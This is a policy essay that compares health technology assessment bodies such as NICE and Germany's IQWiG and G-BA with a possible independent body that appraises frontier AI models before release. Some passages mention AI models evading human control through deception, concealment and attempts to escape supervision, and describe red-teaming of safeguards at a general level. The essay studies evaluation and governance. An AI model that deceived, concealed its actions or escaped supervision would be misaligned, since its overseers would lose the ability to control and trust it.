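# Health technology assessment bodies as a template for independent appraisal of frontier AI models before release

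## What a health technology assessment body does, and what appraising an AI model would involve

A health technology assessment (HTA) body is a public agency that judges whether a health system should use or pay for a treatment, device or service. INAHTA, the agencies' international network, has 54 members in 33 countries, and their work affects the care of more than a billion people. The agencies use criteria set in advance, explain their recommendations, and can revisit a recommendation after doctors have used the product for a while. Developers of the most capable AI models, by contrast, test the models themselves, often with some outside help, and mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Whether HTA bodies could be a template for a standing body that appraises such models before release depends on what HTA bodies do and how much of it is specific to medicine.

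### Two gates for a new medicine

A new medicine usually goes through two reviews before patients routinely receive it. First, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a company may sell it. The regulator examines the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy (whether it works under trial conditions), and judges whether it does more good than harm for the patients it is meant to treat. An HTA body then assesses whether the medicine is worth using or paying for, given what doctors already have. EUPATI's *Key differences between regulatory and HTA decisions* lists the further evidence this requires, including effectiveness relative to the current standard of care, cost-effectiveness, the effect on the budget, and social, ethical, legal and organisational consequences.

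The two agencies can reach different decisions and both be right. Suppose a company tests a new blood-pressure tablet against a placebo and shows that it is safe and effective. The regulator has good grounds to license it. If an older, cheaper tablet works just as well, the HTA body has equally good grounds to advise against paying more for the new one. The new tablet can still be sold legally, but the health service declines to buy it at that price.

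In England the HTA body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS). Since April 2026 companies have been able to choose a route on which the licence and NICE's guidance come out at the same time. Under NICE's (2026) timetable for this route, NICE starts work eight months before the expected licence, and the MHRA starts its review only after NICE has begun. According to the official guidance, *Get medicines to NHS patients earlier via the MHRA-NICE aligned pathway*, medicines are expected to reach patients three to six months sooner as a result. Each body still reaches its own decision on its own standards, and any draft that NICE publishes early must make clear that the final recommendation depends on the licence. An HTA body can therefore do nearly all of its work before a product may be sold, which removes one obvious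 objection to using it as a template for appraising AI models before release.

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines centrally, while member states decide on their use, price and reimbursement. EMA's *Health technology assessment bodies* describes health technology assessment (HTA) as helping member states make those decisions.

Regulators and HTA bodies also have reason to treat uncertainty differently. Gsteiger, Bucher and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal*, start from the argument that a regulator's tolerance of risk should follow that of the patients who will take the medicine. An HTA body advises on public money, and money spent on one treatment cannot go to another, so the whole population loses from a bad choice. They conclude that HTA bodies should apply society's attitude to risk. Two of the four authors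 work for drug companies, which have a stake in how much uncertainty agencies will accept. The point about who bears the loss still holds, and it also applies to AI, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never chose to use it.

### Assessment, appraisal and the terms of comparison

HTA has two stages. Assessment is the technical review of the evidence. Appraisal is the judgement about what should be done, based on the assessment and on stated values. Gsteiger and colleagues compared how eleven organisations and research groups define these terms, and found that accounts of appraisal in particular were variable and often imprecise. None of the definitions covered how to deal with uncertainty.

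Suppose assessors report that a cancer drug extends life by three months on average, that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to five months, and that one patient in five suffers severe nausea. A committee then appraises the drug by deciding whether three months justifies the nausea and the price, and how much weight to give the chance that the real gain is one month. More statistics might narrow the range, but the committee would still have to judge how much an extra month of life is worth. Some agencies finish the appraisal with a grade. France's Haute Autorité de Santé, for example, rates each medicine on a five-step scale from major clinical improvement to none.

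An assessment starts by defining what will be compared, usually in four parts: the patient population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcomes. The comparator is whatever doctors would use if the new product did not exist. Its choice can decide the result, as with the blood-pressure tablet, which looked valuable compared with a dummy pill but pointless compared with its older rival.

Agencies that have to weigh a cancer drug against a hip replacement also need a common unit. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. A patient who lives four years in a condition rated at half of full health has two QALYs. A treatment that raises the rating to three quarters over the same four years adds one QALY, even though the patient lives no longer. Dividing a product's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings gives the incremental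 cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), and the threshold is the highest ICER that an agency normally accepts. In England it is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Ministers chose that range, which matters more than any other number in NICE's method. NICE defends this arrangement on the ground that the government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health.

### Why governments set up these agencies

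Health technology assessment (HTA) began in the United States. According to *History of HTA* (Banta and Jonsson, 2009), the Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress, published its first report on the subject in 1976 and established the basic method of gathering and synthesising existing studies. Its reports encouraged Congress to create the world's first national HTA agency, the National Center for Health Care Technology, which advised Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, on which technologies to cover. The center opened in 1980 and had closed by 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, and as of 2009 HTA had no lasting place in the federal government.

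European countries started later and kept their agencies. Sweden founded its national council in 1987, and France and Catalonia followed soon after. *A history of health technology assessment at the European level* (Banta, Kristensen and Jonsson, 2009) lists eight more countries that set up agencies or formal programmes in the 1990s, including Germany, Denmark and Norway. The British government created NICE in 1999, and Ireland, Belgium, Poland and others joined in the following decade. These governments had all taken on responsibility for universal health coverage. Their populations were ageing, costs were rising, and both the public and the medical profession wanted the new technology, so ministers turned to researchers for evidence about how to spend public money. Banta and Jonsson suggest that political support for HTA may rest mainly on this scarcity of resources.

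HTA bodies were created to address a spending problem, and drug regulators already existed to deal with unsafe products. The case for appraising AI models before release rests mostly on danger, which in medicine is the regulator's responsibility. The HTA body was therefore built for a different purpose, but it is worth copying for AI because of the way it works.

### Fixed criteria, published reasons, review after use

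NICE's unelected committees help decide which patients get which treatments. Culyer (2006), in *NICE’s use of cost effectiveness as an exemplar of a deliberative process*, points out that Parliament and ministers delegated to NICE some of the most value-laden questions in health policy, including what counts as a gain in health. Culyer was the institute's vice chair until 2003 and admits he is too close to it to be fully objective. In his account, NICE needed procedures that would make its guidance acceptable to doctors, patients, managers and manufacturers. Three features of those procedures might transfer to AI.

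A health technology assessment body sets its criteria before it receives a case. NICE's *Introduction to health technology evaluation* opens a public manual of methods, processes and expected timescales, so a company can find out what evidence the committee will want before submitting any. The committee still has discretion, but must exercise it within rules that its critics can read.

HTA bodies also publish their reasons. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* (Oortwijn, Husereau and colleagues, 2022), a good-practice report from two professional societies, advises agencies to document how a committee reached its conclusion, disclose its members and their interests, and state who may appeal and on what grounds. According to the report, a well-run process should give people reason to regard it as fair even when they dislike the outcome. Agencies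 vary widely in how openly they deliberate. The Dutch agency meets in public, the French one meets in private, and NICE does some of each, moving into private session to discuss a company's confidential data. Confidentiality would be a constant issue with AI developers too.

Finally, an agency can reappraise a product. NICE's manual has a chapter on monitoring published guidance to keep it accurate and up to date. An agency can also arrange a second appraisal in advance, through managed access or a review trigger. Managed access gives a promising product temporary funding while its maker or the health service collects more evidence, with a second appraisal at the end. A review trigger is an event, fixed in advance, that reopens the appraisal. However, NICE does not routinely re-evaluate its refusals, and a company that wants a new appraisal needs a good reason, such as significant new evidence.

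### Frontier models and the tests before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text, computer code and often images, and it can write, program, answer questions and operate other software. Customers put it to uses that the developer never chose. A company submits a medicine to a regulator for a named disease and a defined group of patients, but a frontier model has neither, so the four-part scheme of population, intervention, comparison and outcomes is hard to fill in.

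In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by contributors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues reserved the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, producing disinformation tailored to the individual, and evading human control through deception. They included the word "could" because their proposed rules have to apply before anyone knows what a given model can do. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for use in law.

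Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before users get it. To test for dangerous capabilities, testers give the model tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network. They often switch off the model's usual refusals to find out the most it can do. To test safeguards, they turn the refusals and filters back on and have skilled people try to get round them. Testers also examine how the model behaves as an agent, working through a long task by itself with access to tools such as a web browser or a company's files. They look for unauthorised actions, concealment and attempts to escape supervision.

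The developer's own staff normally do most of this work. Outsiders, including private research groups and two government bodies, take part when the developer gives them access. The government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no regulatory powers, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025.

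HTA bodies would call nearly all of this assessment. When a model is found to complete six in ten of the hacking tasks, someone still has to decide whether that result is acceptable and in exchange for what benefit, just as they would if a drug were found to add three months of life. With AI, the company that built the model usually decides. Many developers write down their own thresholds, but unlike those in HTA, these are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, with no benefit weighed against the danger.

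Parts of the HTA pattern already appear in the AI literature under other names. Anderljung and colleagues proposed four minimum standards: thorough risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, standard protocols that link the assessed risk to the terms of release, and continued monitoring. The protocols are a form of fixed criteria. The monitoring standard includes something close to a review trigger, because developers would have to repeat the risk assessment if significant new information emerged about a model's capabilities. The four standards do not include publishing the reasons for a decision.

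Culyer lists twelve circumstances in which a public body is likely to adopt open deliberation like NICE's. They include conflicting interests among those affected, scientifically disputed evidence, substantial uncertainty about key risks, and evidence gathered in one setting for use in another. All four apply to the testing of frontier models, which is another reason to take the comparison seriously. The last applies, for example, when a model is tested in a simulated office to predict how it will behave in a real one.

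### Advising a payer or guarding the market

Banta and colleagues note that most European HTA agencies are advisory bodies with no regulatory functions. NICE is a partial exception, because regulations oblige the NHS to fund treatments it recommends in a technology appraisal, normally within three months. This duty binds the NHS as payer, but doctors can still prescribe something else, and a product NICE rejects stays on the market for anyone willing to pay for it.

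A licence differs from an HTA appraisal because a product cannot lawfully be sold without one. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for frontier models among their options, and the proposals for an "FDA for AI" develop the same idea. An agency modelled on an HTA body would instead judge each model on known criteria, publish its reasons and review its verdict later, but the developer could release the model whatever the verdict. A country could also have both a licensing regulator and an appraisal body, as Britain does for medicines.

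The effect of such a verdict would depend on who acted on it. In health, the payer does, but frontier AI has no single buyer in the same position. A health service that declines a poor medicine can spend the money on something better, which largely solves the problem its HTA body exists to solve. But if a government department declines a dangerous AI model, it protects only itself from the model's errors. The model is still on sale to everyone else, including the people the testers worried would misuse it.

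## NICE in England: fixed criteria, published reasons and appeals

The NHS must pay for the medicines that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal. A favourable appraisal is therefore so valuable to drug companies that they accept a long procedure, much of it in public, to get one. NICE (2022) sets out that procedure in a 193-page manual, last updated in March 2026. The most common route is the single technology appraisal, in which a committee considers one medicine for one group of patients.

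### Choosing the question

Companies register the medicines they are developing on UK PharmaScan, a database that, according to UK government guidance, helps health organisations look out for new treatments. Since May 2024 NICE has used a single prioritisation board to decide which topics to take up.

NICE then drafts a scope, which sets the question the committee will answer. Suppose a company develops a new drug for a progressive lung disease. The scope might define the population as adults whose disease is still getting worse, the intervention as the new drug, and the comparator as the older drug that NHS specialists now give these patients. The outcomes might be survival, breathlessness, hospital stays, side effects and quality of life. At this stage NICE lists every comparator that could be relevant, including unlicensed treatments if NHS doctors routinely use them. The committee can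 make recommendations only for the use the scope describes.

NICE sends the draft scope to patient groups, professional bodies, NHS organisations and the makers of rival treatments, who normally have 28 days to comment. This makes it hard for a company to get a weak comparator accepted, because its competitors and future customers can object.

### The company's case and the outside critique

The company has 56 days from NICE's formal invitation to submit its evidence on a standard template. *Developing the guidance*, the process chapter of NICE's manual, requires the company's medical director to sign a statement that the company has disclosed all relevant clinical trial data. The company must also let the licensing regulator pass trial data directly to NICE. The company normally supplies an economic model as well, a program that projects costs and health over patients' lives, and NICE gets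 full access to the code.

The submission is the company's case for its drug, so NICE sends it to an external assessment group, a team of researchers. The group checks the trials and the economic model, asks for missing analyses, and can change the company's assumptions and rerun the model. It then writes a report on how well the drug works and its cost relative to its health benefits. The company may correct factual errors in the report, but the group alone is responsible for its content.

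NICE warns that it cannot set absolute timelines for every stage, but most stages have a limit.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Consultation on the draft scope | 28 days, or 14 if little is in doubt |
| Company's evidence submission | 56 days from the invitation |
| NICE's request for clarification | Within 21 days of the submission |
| Company's answer | 14 days |
| NICE's decision on how to proceed | Normally within 14 days of the external report |
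| Written comments on the external report (optional stage) | 28 days |
| Draft guidance, if the committee needs to consult | Usually within 21 days of the first meeting |
| Consultation on the draft | 28 days |
| Final draft guidance | Usually within 35 days of the last meeting |
| Appeal | 15 working days |
| Start of NHS funding | Normally within three months of publication |

For a medicine that goes to consultation, the main time limits between the invitation and the appeal deadline add up to 28 weeks. This total excludes the time the external group needs to write its report and the wait for committee dates.

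Regulations require NICE to recover the cost of an appraisal from the company that expects to market the product. NICE's *Costs* page lists the fee for a single technology appraisal in 2024/25 and 2025/26 as £186,100 for a large company and £46,525 for a small one. Barham reported in *NICE to consult on inflation-busting fee increases* that the planned fee for large companies was a 23% rise.

An agency that takes fees from the companies it judges has a conflict of interest. Under NICE's *Charging procedure*, NICE has no contract with the company and can pause the work if the fee has not arrived before NICE issues the invitation. A company therefore cannot hold back its fee to punish a refusal. When NICE first proposed charging, drug companies hoped to discuss reforms to its methods as well, but NICE ruled out any negotiation, according to Pink Sheet's *As Appraisal Fees Loom, NICE Says No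 To Industry Calls For Reform*.

### The arithmetic

The external group's report and the company's model both lead to an estimate of the ICER:

ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

Suppose the new lung drug costs the NHS £25,200 per patient, the older drug costs £6,000, and no other costs differ. The extra cost is £19,200. If the new drug adds 0.6 QALYs per patient on average, the ICER is £19,200 ÷ 0.6, or £32,000 per QALY, which is within NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000.

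An ICER gives the price of a year of health, but it does not show how much health the NHS as a whole gains or loses by paying it. Net health benefit does:

Net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

The second term is an estimate of the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere in the NHS. At a threshold of £25,000, £19,200 would have bought 0.768 QALYs for other patients. The new drug produces only 0.6, a net loss of 0.168 QALYs per patient treated, or 168 per thousand. At £35,000, the money would have bought only about 0.549 QALYs elsewhere, so the drug produces a net gain of 51 QALYs per thousand patients. NICE asks to see the result at both values. The results differ only because of the assumption about what the rest of the NHS could do with the money.

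Committees can give extra weight to QALYs if the disease is severe. They measure severity in two ways, both based on the health that patients will lose despite current treatment. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population. The proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs patients would otherwise expect.

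| QALY weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

The committee applies whichever measure gives the higher weight. This matters because an 80-year-old does not have 18 QALYs left to lose, while a child can lose 18 and still keep a sizeable share of the expected total. If people with the lung disease could otherwise expect 14 more QALYs and will get 1.4 on the older drug, they lose 12.6 QALYs, or 90% of the total. Both measures give a weight of 1.2, so the committee can treat the new drug's 0.6 QALYs as 0.72. The weighted ICER falls to about £26,700. The weighted net benefit rises to 171 QALYs per thousand patients at £35,000, but at £25,000 there is still a net loss of 48.

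The weighting does not create any health, so at the lower threshold the NHS still gives up 168 QALYs per thousand patients when every QALY is counted equally. NICE accepts such losses because it sees an ethical case for valuing health gains in severe disease more highly. It asks for the figures with and without the weight so that anyone can see how much health is given up.

### What the committee adds

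NICE has no cut-off at which a medicine automatically passes or fails. Below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate, and if it still refuses the medicine, it must say which inputs it found implausible or too uncertain. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must refer explicitly to the certainty of the estimate, to benefits the QALY doesn't capture and to health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the medicine has to get stronger as the ICER rises.

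Uncertainty can matter more than the central estimate. If the new lung drug adds 0.8 QALYs, its ICER is £24,000 and the committee has an easy decision, but if it adds only 0.4, the ICER is £48,000. NICE tells its committees to consider how likely a wrong decision is and how it would affect patients and the NHS. Committees are normally more cautious when the evidence is weaker, and they want more certainty when a product will take a large share of the budget. They may accept more doubt for rare diseases, for children, and for innovative and complex technologies, where good evidence is hard to collect. Even then, NICE tells them to be careful when a company could have produced better evidence but didn't.

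The committee hears most of this evidence in public, usually in an online meeting. Members declare their interests. Clinical and patient experts help explain the evidence, the external group answers questions about its report, and the company answers questions and corrects factual errors. Everyone except the committee and NICE's staff then leaves, and the committee agrees its recommendation, normally by consensus. The staff take no part in the decision. According to NICE's charging procedure, two committee meetings and the preparation for them account for 58% of the work behind an appraisal, or about £108,000 of a large company's fee.

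NICE has a committee make the decision, although relying on a spreadsheet would be much cheaper. NICE admits that it does not know the costs and health gains of all the care that a new drug displaces, so its threshold is an estimate. The other inputs are just as open to argument. Someone has to settle on a figure for the health gain before the cost-effectiveness ratio can be calculated, so the ratio cannot resolve a dispute about the evidence. Culyer treats cost-effectiveness analysis as one part of a deliberative process. Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, gave a further reason for using a committee when he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry that patients tell NICE's committee about benefits that do not appear in the research data.

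Discretion makes the criteria less fixed than they look. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of the changes NICE made to its methods in 2022, argues that committees once exceeded the usual threshold only in special cases but now do so as a rule. The separate route for very rare diseases also departs from that threshold. Its limit is £100,000 per QALY, and a treatment that adds 30 or more QALYs per patient gets a weight of three, which in effect raises the limit to £300,000. Companies can still read all of this in advance, but the range of £25,000 to £35,000 describes only part of what NICE does.

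A committee can recommend a drug for everyone its licence covers or for a narrower group, fund it temporarily under managed access, restrict it to research, or refuse it. NICE (2025) reports that it approved 91% of the medicines it appraised over five years. That figure excludes appraisals that ended early, and *What Is Driving the Increase in Terminated NICE Appraisals?* found that the share of these early endings due to cost-effectiveness rose from zero in 2008–2011 to 46% in 2023–2026. The refusals therefore omit some drugs that a committee would have turned down.

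The approval rate is also high because a company can change the price. If the committee turns a drug down and its reasoning is clear, the company has seven days to accept the committee's assumptions and offer a bigger discount. The chair can then decide whether the new price is likely to be enough. In the lung example, a cut of £1,200 per patient would bring the ICER down from £32,000 to £30,000. An AI developer could not win approval for a dangerous model this way, because a lower price would not make the model safer. The developer would have to strengthen the safeguards, and the appraisal body would have to test them again.

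NICE normally consults on a draft only if the committee intends to refuse or restrict a product, or wants more data or clearer commercial terms. An unrestricted recommendation usually goes straight to final guidance. The procedure is a sensible way to protect patients and companies from a mistaken refusal. For AI models, a mistaken approval would often be more dangerous, so a body that copied NICE's procedure would also need to consult on draft approvals.

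### What companies may keep secret

NICE publishes the committee's papers, including the company's submission and the external group's report, with confidential passages blacked out. Much of the redacted text concerns prices. Drug companies often give the NHS discounts that they do not want other countries or competitors to see, and a published ICER can reveal them.

Suppose the lung drug's list price is £30,000 per patient and the older drug's public price is £6,000. If NICE published the ICER of £32,000 and the gain of 0.6 QALYs, anyone could multiply the two to get the extra cost of £19,200, add the £6,000, and find that the NHS pays £25,200 for the lung drug, a secret discount of 16%. In many appraisals NICE therefore says only whether the ICER is above or below the level at which the drug might be good value. When it withholds the ICER, it should still publish the QALY gain.

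NICE does not let companies redact a study's methods, clinical data that is already public or awaiting publication, the critical appraisal of the trials, or clinical opinions and assumptions. If a company withholds unpublished clinical results that matter to the decision, it must normally describe what they show. The committee and the external group see everything, and clinical and patient experts see everything except certain confidential prices. Other participants can ask for the economic model if they sign a confidentiality agreement, and they must delete it once NICE publishes its guidance.

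The owner of the data makes the final decision on whether NICE may release it. But if someone challenges the confidentiality, the owner must defend it publicly with evidence, or NICE may treat the information as no longer confidential. Protecting confidential data is also a practical burden for NICE, which recorded eight confidentiality breaches in its medicines work in 2025/26 and aims for no more than eight in 2026/27.

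Readers of NICE's guidance can usually follow the medical argument even when the price is redacted. Redaction would be a bigger problem for AI appraisals, because the most sensitive material would often be the test results themselves. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack would explain the verdict, but it would also show attackers what to try.

### Appeals

Consultees, including the company and participating patient and professional groups, have 15 working days to appeal against the final draft. The regulation on *NICE recommendations* allows an appeal on the grounds that NICE failed to act fairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in light of the evidence. A company cannot win just by arguing that a different committee might have said yes. NICE's *Making an appeal* adds that anyone who noticed unfairness during the appraisal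 and kept quiet may find the panel less sympathetic later. One of NICE's non-executive directors screens each appeal, and the panel that hears it comes from a group approved by the health secretary. NICE's *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* page lists seven hearing dates between September 2025 and March 2026.

An appeal can make NICE revisit part of a decision, as Janssen's did after NICE declined to recommend esketamine (Spravato), a nasal spray for depression. The appeal panel upheld one of Janssen's nine points. According to Citeline's *Janssen Secures Only Partial Win In Appeal Against English Funding Snub*, the panel found that NICE had acted unfairly by not fully explaining how it took the uncertainties in the evidence into account. The committee had to meet again to deal with that point.

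The panel objected that the committee had not fully explained its reasons at the step where it used its judgement, but did not say that the refusal was wrong. Committees must therefore explain their judgements as well as their calculations, and a company can enforce this duty. Few AI developers face a comparable duty when they decide that a test result is good enough for release.

Patient groups can also win appeals. The charity Solving Kids' Cancer appealed when NICE declined to recommend dinutuximab for a small number of children with high-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Pink Sheet's *Unituxin Appeal Win Suggests NICE STA Process Is Not Appropriate* reports that the appeal panel found that NICE had exceeded its powers and made an unreasonable recommendation.

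*The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process?* counted 114 appeals up to December 2020. Of these, 50 were against single technology appraisals, and NICE had published 463 such appraisals. Public information was available on 39 appeals against single technology appraisals and appraisals for very rare diseases. Panels upheld 38% of these, and 46% of the successful appeals led to a substantially better recommendation for the product, or about one in six of the 39. Most appellants can realistically hope only for a better explanation or a reconsideration.

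### The duty to pay

NICE's appraisals are binding because the NHS has a duty to fund the treatments they recommend. Without that duty, a local NHS body that was short of money could agree with the guidance and still spend the money on something else. NICE's clinical guidelines carry no such duty.

NICE must allow longer than three months if, for example, staff need training first or hospitals lack the necessary equipment. A drug that is good value for each patient can still be hard to afford all at once, so if a medicine looks likely to cost more than £40 million in any of its first three years, NHS England negotiates with the company and may ask NICE for more time.

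NICE assumes a fixed NHS budget, so when a hospital has to fund a newly recommended drug, the money must come from some other service, and nobody can say in advance which one. Benger gave the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee the example of recent dementia drugs, which NICE had not approved because it did not think they brought enough benefit for the cost. He argued that paying for them would have meant cutting services that offer better value. He accepted that this feels very unfair to a patient who goes without.

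### Ministers and the threshold

Because the NHS must pay for what NICE recommends, a change in the cost-effectiveness threshold changes NHS spending. On 1 December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the usual range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* called it the first major adjustment in more than two decades. The rise was part of a UK–US agreement on medicine prices, alongside a deal to remove tariffs on pharmaceuticals.

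To make the change, ministers took a new power to direct NICE on its standard threshold, through regulations that the UK government (2026) laid before Parliament on 3 March. NICE no longer has to consult on changes to its methods that follow from such a direction. *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* (Andrews and Macaulay) dates the new range from 24 March 2026. Until the direction came, NICE kept judging drugs by the old range, with separate arrangements for companies that argued the new range could turn a refusal into a recommendation.

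The lung drug would have benefited from the new range. At £30,000 per QALY, the top of the old range, funding it meant a net loss to the NHS of 40 QALYs per thousand patients. At £35,000, the same drug at the same price brings a net gain of 51. Benger told the Lords he expected NICE to approve three to five more medicines a year under the new range. He gave the example of givinostat, a Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug, which NICE approved towards the top of the range soon after the change and very probably could not have recommended before.

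The higher threshold also lets companies charge more for drugs that would have passed anyway. A gain of 0.6 QALYs justifies an extra cost of up to £18,000 at £30,000 per QALY and up to £21,000 at £35,000, and the additional £3,000 buys no extra health. Benger acknowledged that medicine prices might rise generally, but he could not quantify the cost. He said nobody can observe which drugs NICE would have approved, and at what price, if the threshold had stayed where it was. Lord Drayson, a member of the committee, replied that judgements about the future always rest on estimates and asked how the government could have negotiated without an estimate.

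There is a strong case that the change weakens NICE's independence. According to NICE, the right threshold depends on how much health the NHS gives up elsewhere when it pays for a new drug, and a trade negotiation provides no evidence about that. A minister who wants lower tariffs or more investment by drug companies can now change the results of many borderline appraisals without intervening in any of them, and NICE does not have to consult doctors or patients on the new figure.

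The UK government describes the power as limited. It applies only to the threshold, and committees still decide each case and must publish their reasons. Ministers held a consultation before taking the power. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, defended it in a statement from NICE (2025) on the grounds that health spending is for the government to decide, and Benger repeated that defence before the Lords.

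Roberts's argument works better for the size of the NHS budget than for the threshold. Parliament and ministers should decide how much tax money goes to health. But if the threshold rises and the budget does not rise enough to cover it, the NHS spends more on new medicines and less on other care, which is a different decision that harms different people. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the figures. Benger understood that the government had completed an impact assessment, but in June 2026 he had not seen it and did not believe ministers had published it.

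## Germany and the European Union: separating the evidence from the decision

Germany does not use a cost-per-QALY threshold. Once a new medicine is licensed, the company can sell it at any price it chooses, and the statutory health insurers pay that price at first. Within six months a public committee rates how much better the drug is than existing treatment, and the insurers use the rating to negotiate a new price. *Drugs assessed by IQWiG* dates this system to 2011, when the AMNOG law made the assessment compulsory for most medicines with new active ingredients.

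Researchers at the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assess the company's evidence. A separate institution, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), then decides what rating the drug gets. Five of the committee's 13 voting members come from the insurers, five from organisations of doctors, dentists and hospitals, and three, including the chair, are impartial. Patient representatives can speak but not vote.

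The insurers on the G-BA want low prices and the doctors want freedom to prescribe, so the committee's members have a stake in its decisions. IQWiG, whose researchers assess the evidence, has no vote. According to IQWiG's assessments, the G-BA publishes IQWiG's findings and most of the company's dossier on its website, invites comments, and only then decides. Readers can therefore check what the researchers concluded before the committee voted. NICE similarly divides the work between an external assessment group and its committee, but it runs both stages.

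### Grading the benefit and the certainty

German regulations define six possible ratings for a drug, according to IQWiG's *EAB methods* (2024). Four describe its added benefit over existing treatment as major, considerable, minor or non-quantifiable. The other two are for drugs with no proven added benefit and drugs with less benefit than the comparator. "Non-quantifiable" means the drug has an added benefit but the data do not show how large it is.

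IQWiG also grades its certainty that the benefit exists as a hint, an indication or proof, from weakest to strongest. One good trial usually supports an indication, and proof normally requires at least two. In October 2026, for example, IQWiG (2026) found an indication of considerable added benefit for encorafenib, combined with another cancer drug and chemotherapy, as a first treatment for bowel cancer that has spread.

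To grade the extent of the benefit, IQWiG usually starts from the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome on the new drug divided by the risk on the comparator. A relative risk of 0.80 for death means that patients on the new drug were 20% less likely to die during the trial. Any such figure is an estimate with a margin of error, so IQWiG looks at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the least favourable value reasonably compatible with the data. IQWiG (2024) explains that it set separate thresholds for different kinds of outcome in 2011. To earn each grade, the upper end of the interval has to fall below these values:

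| Outcome | Minor | Considerable | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Serious symptoms or side effects, and quality of life | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75* |
| Less serious symptoms or side effects | 0.90 | 0.80 | Not available |

*The outcome must also affect at least 5% of patients in one of the groups.

Suppose the relative risk of death in a trial is 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.92. The upper end is below 0.95 but above 0.85, so the benefit is considerable. A smaller trial with the same result might have an interval from 0.65 to 0.98, and the benefit would be minor. A very large trial with an interval from 0.76 to 0.84 would show a major benefit. A company therefore has a reason to run a trial large enough to estimate the effect precisely. IQWiG then weighs the results for all outcomes against each other, and a serious side effect can cancel out a benefit.

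An AI appraisal body could also grade the strength of the evidence separately from the size of the effect, without putting a price on anything. "Proof of a minor increase in what an amateur hacker can do" and "a hint of a major increase" are very different warnings, and a single score would hide the difference. The German thresholds would be harder to copy, because they depend on counts of events, such as deaths, in randomised groups of patients, while most tests of AI models measure performance on set tasks.

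### Lecanemab

Lecanemab (Leqembi), made by Eisai, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The EU licensed it on 15 April 2025 for people in the early stages of the disease who do not carry two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, which raises the risk of brain swelling and bleeding during treatment. Its passage through the German system followed the legal deadlines closely:

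| Step | Deadline | Lecanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, with the company's dossier | – | 1 September 2025 |
| IQWiG's assessment | Three months after launch | 1 December 2025 |
| IQWiG's additional analysis | – | 30 January 2026 |
| G-BA's decision | Six months after launch | 19 February 2026 |
| New price takes effect, backdated if necessary | Six months after launch | 1 March 2026 |
| End of price negotiations | Six months after the decision | August 2026 |
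| Arbitration, if the negotiations fail | Three further months | November 2026 |

The G-BA had set the comparators before IQWiG began. IQWiG had to answer separate questions for two groups of patients. For people with mild cognitive impairment, who have memory problems but can still manage daily life, the comparator was watchful waiting. For people with mild dementia, it was donepezil, galantamine or rivastigmine, older drugs that relieve symptoms. Both groups were also supposed to get non-drug treatment, such as memory training, where appropriate.

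Eisai's main trial had compared lecanemab with a placebo in about 1,800 people, many of whom stayed on their existing dementia drugs. After 18 months both groups had declined, but the lecanemab group by 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. That result was enough for a licence, but the G-BA could not tell from it whether patients with mild dementia would do better on lecanemab alone than on donepezil. IQWiG wrote an additional analysis after the consultation, *Lecanemab (early Alzheimer's disease)*, and still found no relevant study for those patients.

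The G-BA decided that lecanemab had no proven added benefit. For mild cognitive impairment, the comparator was best supportive care, meaning the best available treatment of symptoms (G-BA, 2026). According to Alzheimer Europe's *Gemeinsame Bundesausschuss finds no added benefit for lecanemab in Germany*, the G-BA found neither relevant advantages nor relevant disadvantages compared with standard treatment. It judged the therapeutic relevance of the data qualitatively instead of using IQWiG's method for grading the extent of benefit (G-BA, 2026). It is free to do so, and anyone who disagrees can compare its published reasons with IQWiG's assessment.

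Doctors can still prescribe lecanemab without new restrictions. But the decision greatly weakened Eisai's position in the price negotiations, because a drug without proven added benefit should normally cost no more than its comparator, and the older dementia drugs are cheap. The neurologist Peter Berlit told PTA IN LOVE's *Leqembi* that Eisai very probably could not cut the price that far and might withdraw the drug from Germany. In November 2026, APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Alzheimer* reported that German doctors had been using lecanemab and a similar drug, donanemab, for about a year.

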